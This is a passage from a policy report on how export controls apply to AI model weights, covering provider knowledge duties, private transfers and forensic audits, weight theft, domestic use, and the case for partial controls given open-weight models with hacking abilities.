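The law gives companies mixed incentives to monitor their users. BIS said in 2009 that even a provider whose service is exempt may not knowingly assist the development of chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is happening, but the provider does not have to police its servers. A company that monitors its users may therefore discover facts that oblige it to act, while a competitor that monitors less remains ignorant. American rules limit this problem by also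 treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but a company can fail to notice something without deliberately avoiding it.

### Private transfers and audits

Export law applies most clearly when a company sends listed weights to a particular person abroad, whether by email, through a shared folder or on a hard drive in someone's luggage.

Lewis Roca's *BIS Final Rule On Cloud Computing* explains that a US exception lets a company send or store controlled technology and software abroad without a licence if it encrypts them well enough and does not intentionally store them in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. For example, an American developer could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Brazil. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt weights before it can run them, so the exception would not cover a working copy for a Brazilian customer.

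Customs officers cannot inspect a file transfer at the border. Brockmann writes in a SIPRI paper that authorities instead need special investigative procedures, such as audits that use digital forensics. Investigators auditing an AI developer would probably begin with its licences and its list of controlled models. They could then compare these with storage permissions, download logs and emails, and check whether foreign staff or customers had opened files they were not allowed to see. Forensic specialists might also recover deleted messages or find traces of a file on a laptop.

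Investigators can identify an exact copy of a file from its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents. But fine-tuning a model changes its weights and therefore the hash, so investigators would have to identify a modified copy by comparing the models' weights or behaviour. This is harder if the suspected copy is on a server in another country.

All this assumes that investigators know where to look. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Those that don't will neither apply for licences nor keep the records an auditor needs. Governments also rely on exporters to report their own mistakes. In a talk for American research universities, Burns (2013) said that the University of Massachusetts at Lowell had agreed to a $100,000 fine, which BIS suspended, over an atmospheric sensor for Pakistan's space agency. The sensor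 was not on the control list, but the agency was on an American list of restricted buyers. Burns thought the university had probably reported itself.

That case involved a physical device and a named foreign partner, with whom the researchers had published an article. A professor who shares a folder of model weights may leave no record except a line in a server log. The charges against FinFisher's managers show that prosecutors can also pursue software exports, but sales to governments usually leave a record of contracts and payments, which an informal exchange between researchers does not.

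### Theft

Someone who steals listed weights will not apply for an export licence. Copying the weights to a server abroad may break export law as well as hacking laws, but an extra charge is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. Export controls can help more by requiring licence holders to protect the weights they receive.

The American rule of January 2025 would have slowed the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data could leave approved data centres abroad. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 2 hours and 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing the theft.

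The security conditions in an export licence protect only the copies that a company exports. The original weights usually sit on the developer's servers at home, where no licence is needed and so those conditions do not apply. A government worried about theft would need a separate domestic rule for those servers. Without one, a theft might go unnoticed until a foreign model appeared that behaved much like the stolen one.

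### Use inside the exporting country

Export controls govern transfers across borders or to foreigners. An American who asks an American chatbot about nerve agents, or runs an American model on a computer in the United States, is not exporting anything, so longer control lists and stricter licences would not affect him.

American law has one rule that partly fills this gap. BIS prohibits Americans from supporting the development of chemical or biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide" without a licence. Read literally, this includes the United States, so it could apply to a company that knowingly helped a domestic customer. The parallel rules for nuclear weapons and missiles exempt some countries or apply only to certain ones. A related rule, BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, also covers "in-country" transfers, but the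 regulations use that term to mean transfers within a foreign country.

The worldwide rule still depends on what the company knows, and it restricts helpers more than the weapon-maker. Criminal law already forbids him to make such weapons, and the police are more likely than export officials to catch him, perhaps after a tip from a chemical supplier or the AI company. To limit the help he gets from a chatbot, a government would need a safety rule that applied to all users, such as one requiring AI companies to block certain answers.

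### Why partial controls may still be worthwhile

Some observers think open models have already made restrictions on closed ones pointless. Uren (2026) argues this about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, that organisations should prepare for attackers with these hacking abilities.

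But a delay gives organisations time to prepare. Anthropic initially gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that could build complex exploits by itself. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic restricted the model by choice, and it has an interest in showing that this worked. Still, an export control could give defenders a similar period if it let them use the model.

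They would also have to distribute their fixes quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. In biology, governments could use a delay to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stock medicines, but a few months is a short time for either.

Customer checks can be useful even if they catch few people. A company that has to justify an export of weights must find out who the buyer is and how the buyer will protect the weights, and officials can compare the answers with intelligence the company lacks. An export rule covering online access could also protect people from domestic attackers, if the developer found it easier to block dangerous answers for everyone than to identify foreign users.

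Legal liability matters most after a company has found something suspicious. Without a legal duty, its managers might keep serving a large customer despite their suspicions. Under the American rule on chemical and biological weapons, they would risk prosecution if they knowingly continued to help, even if the customer used the model only online.
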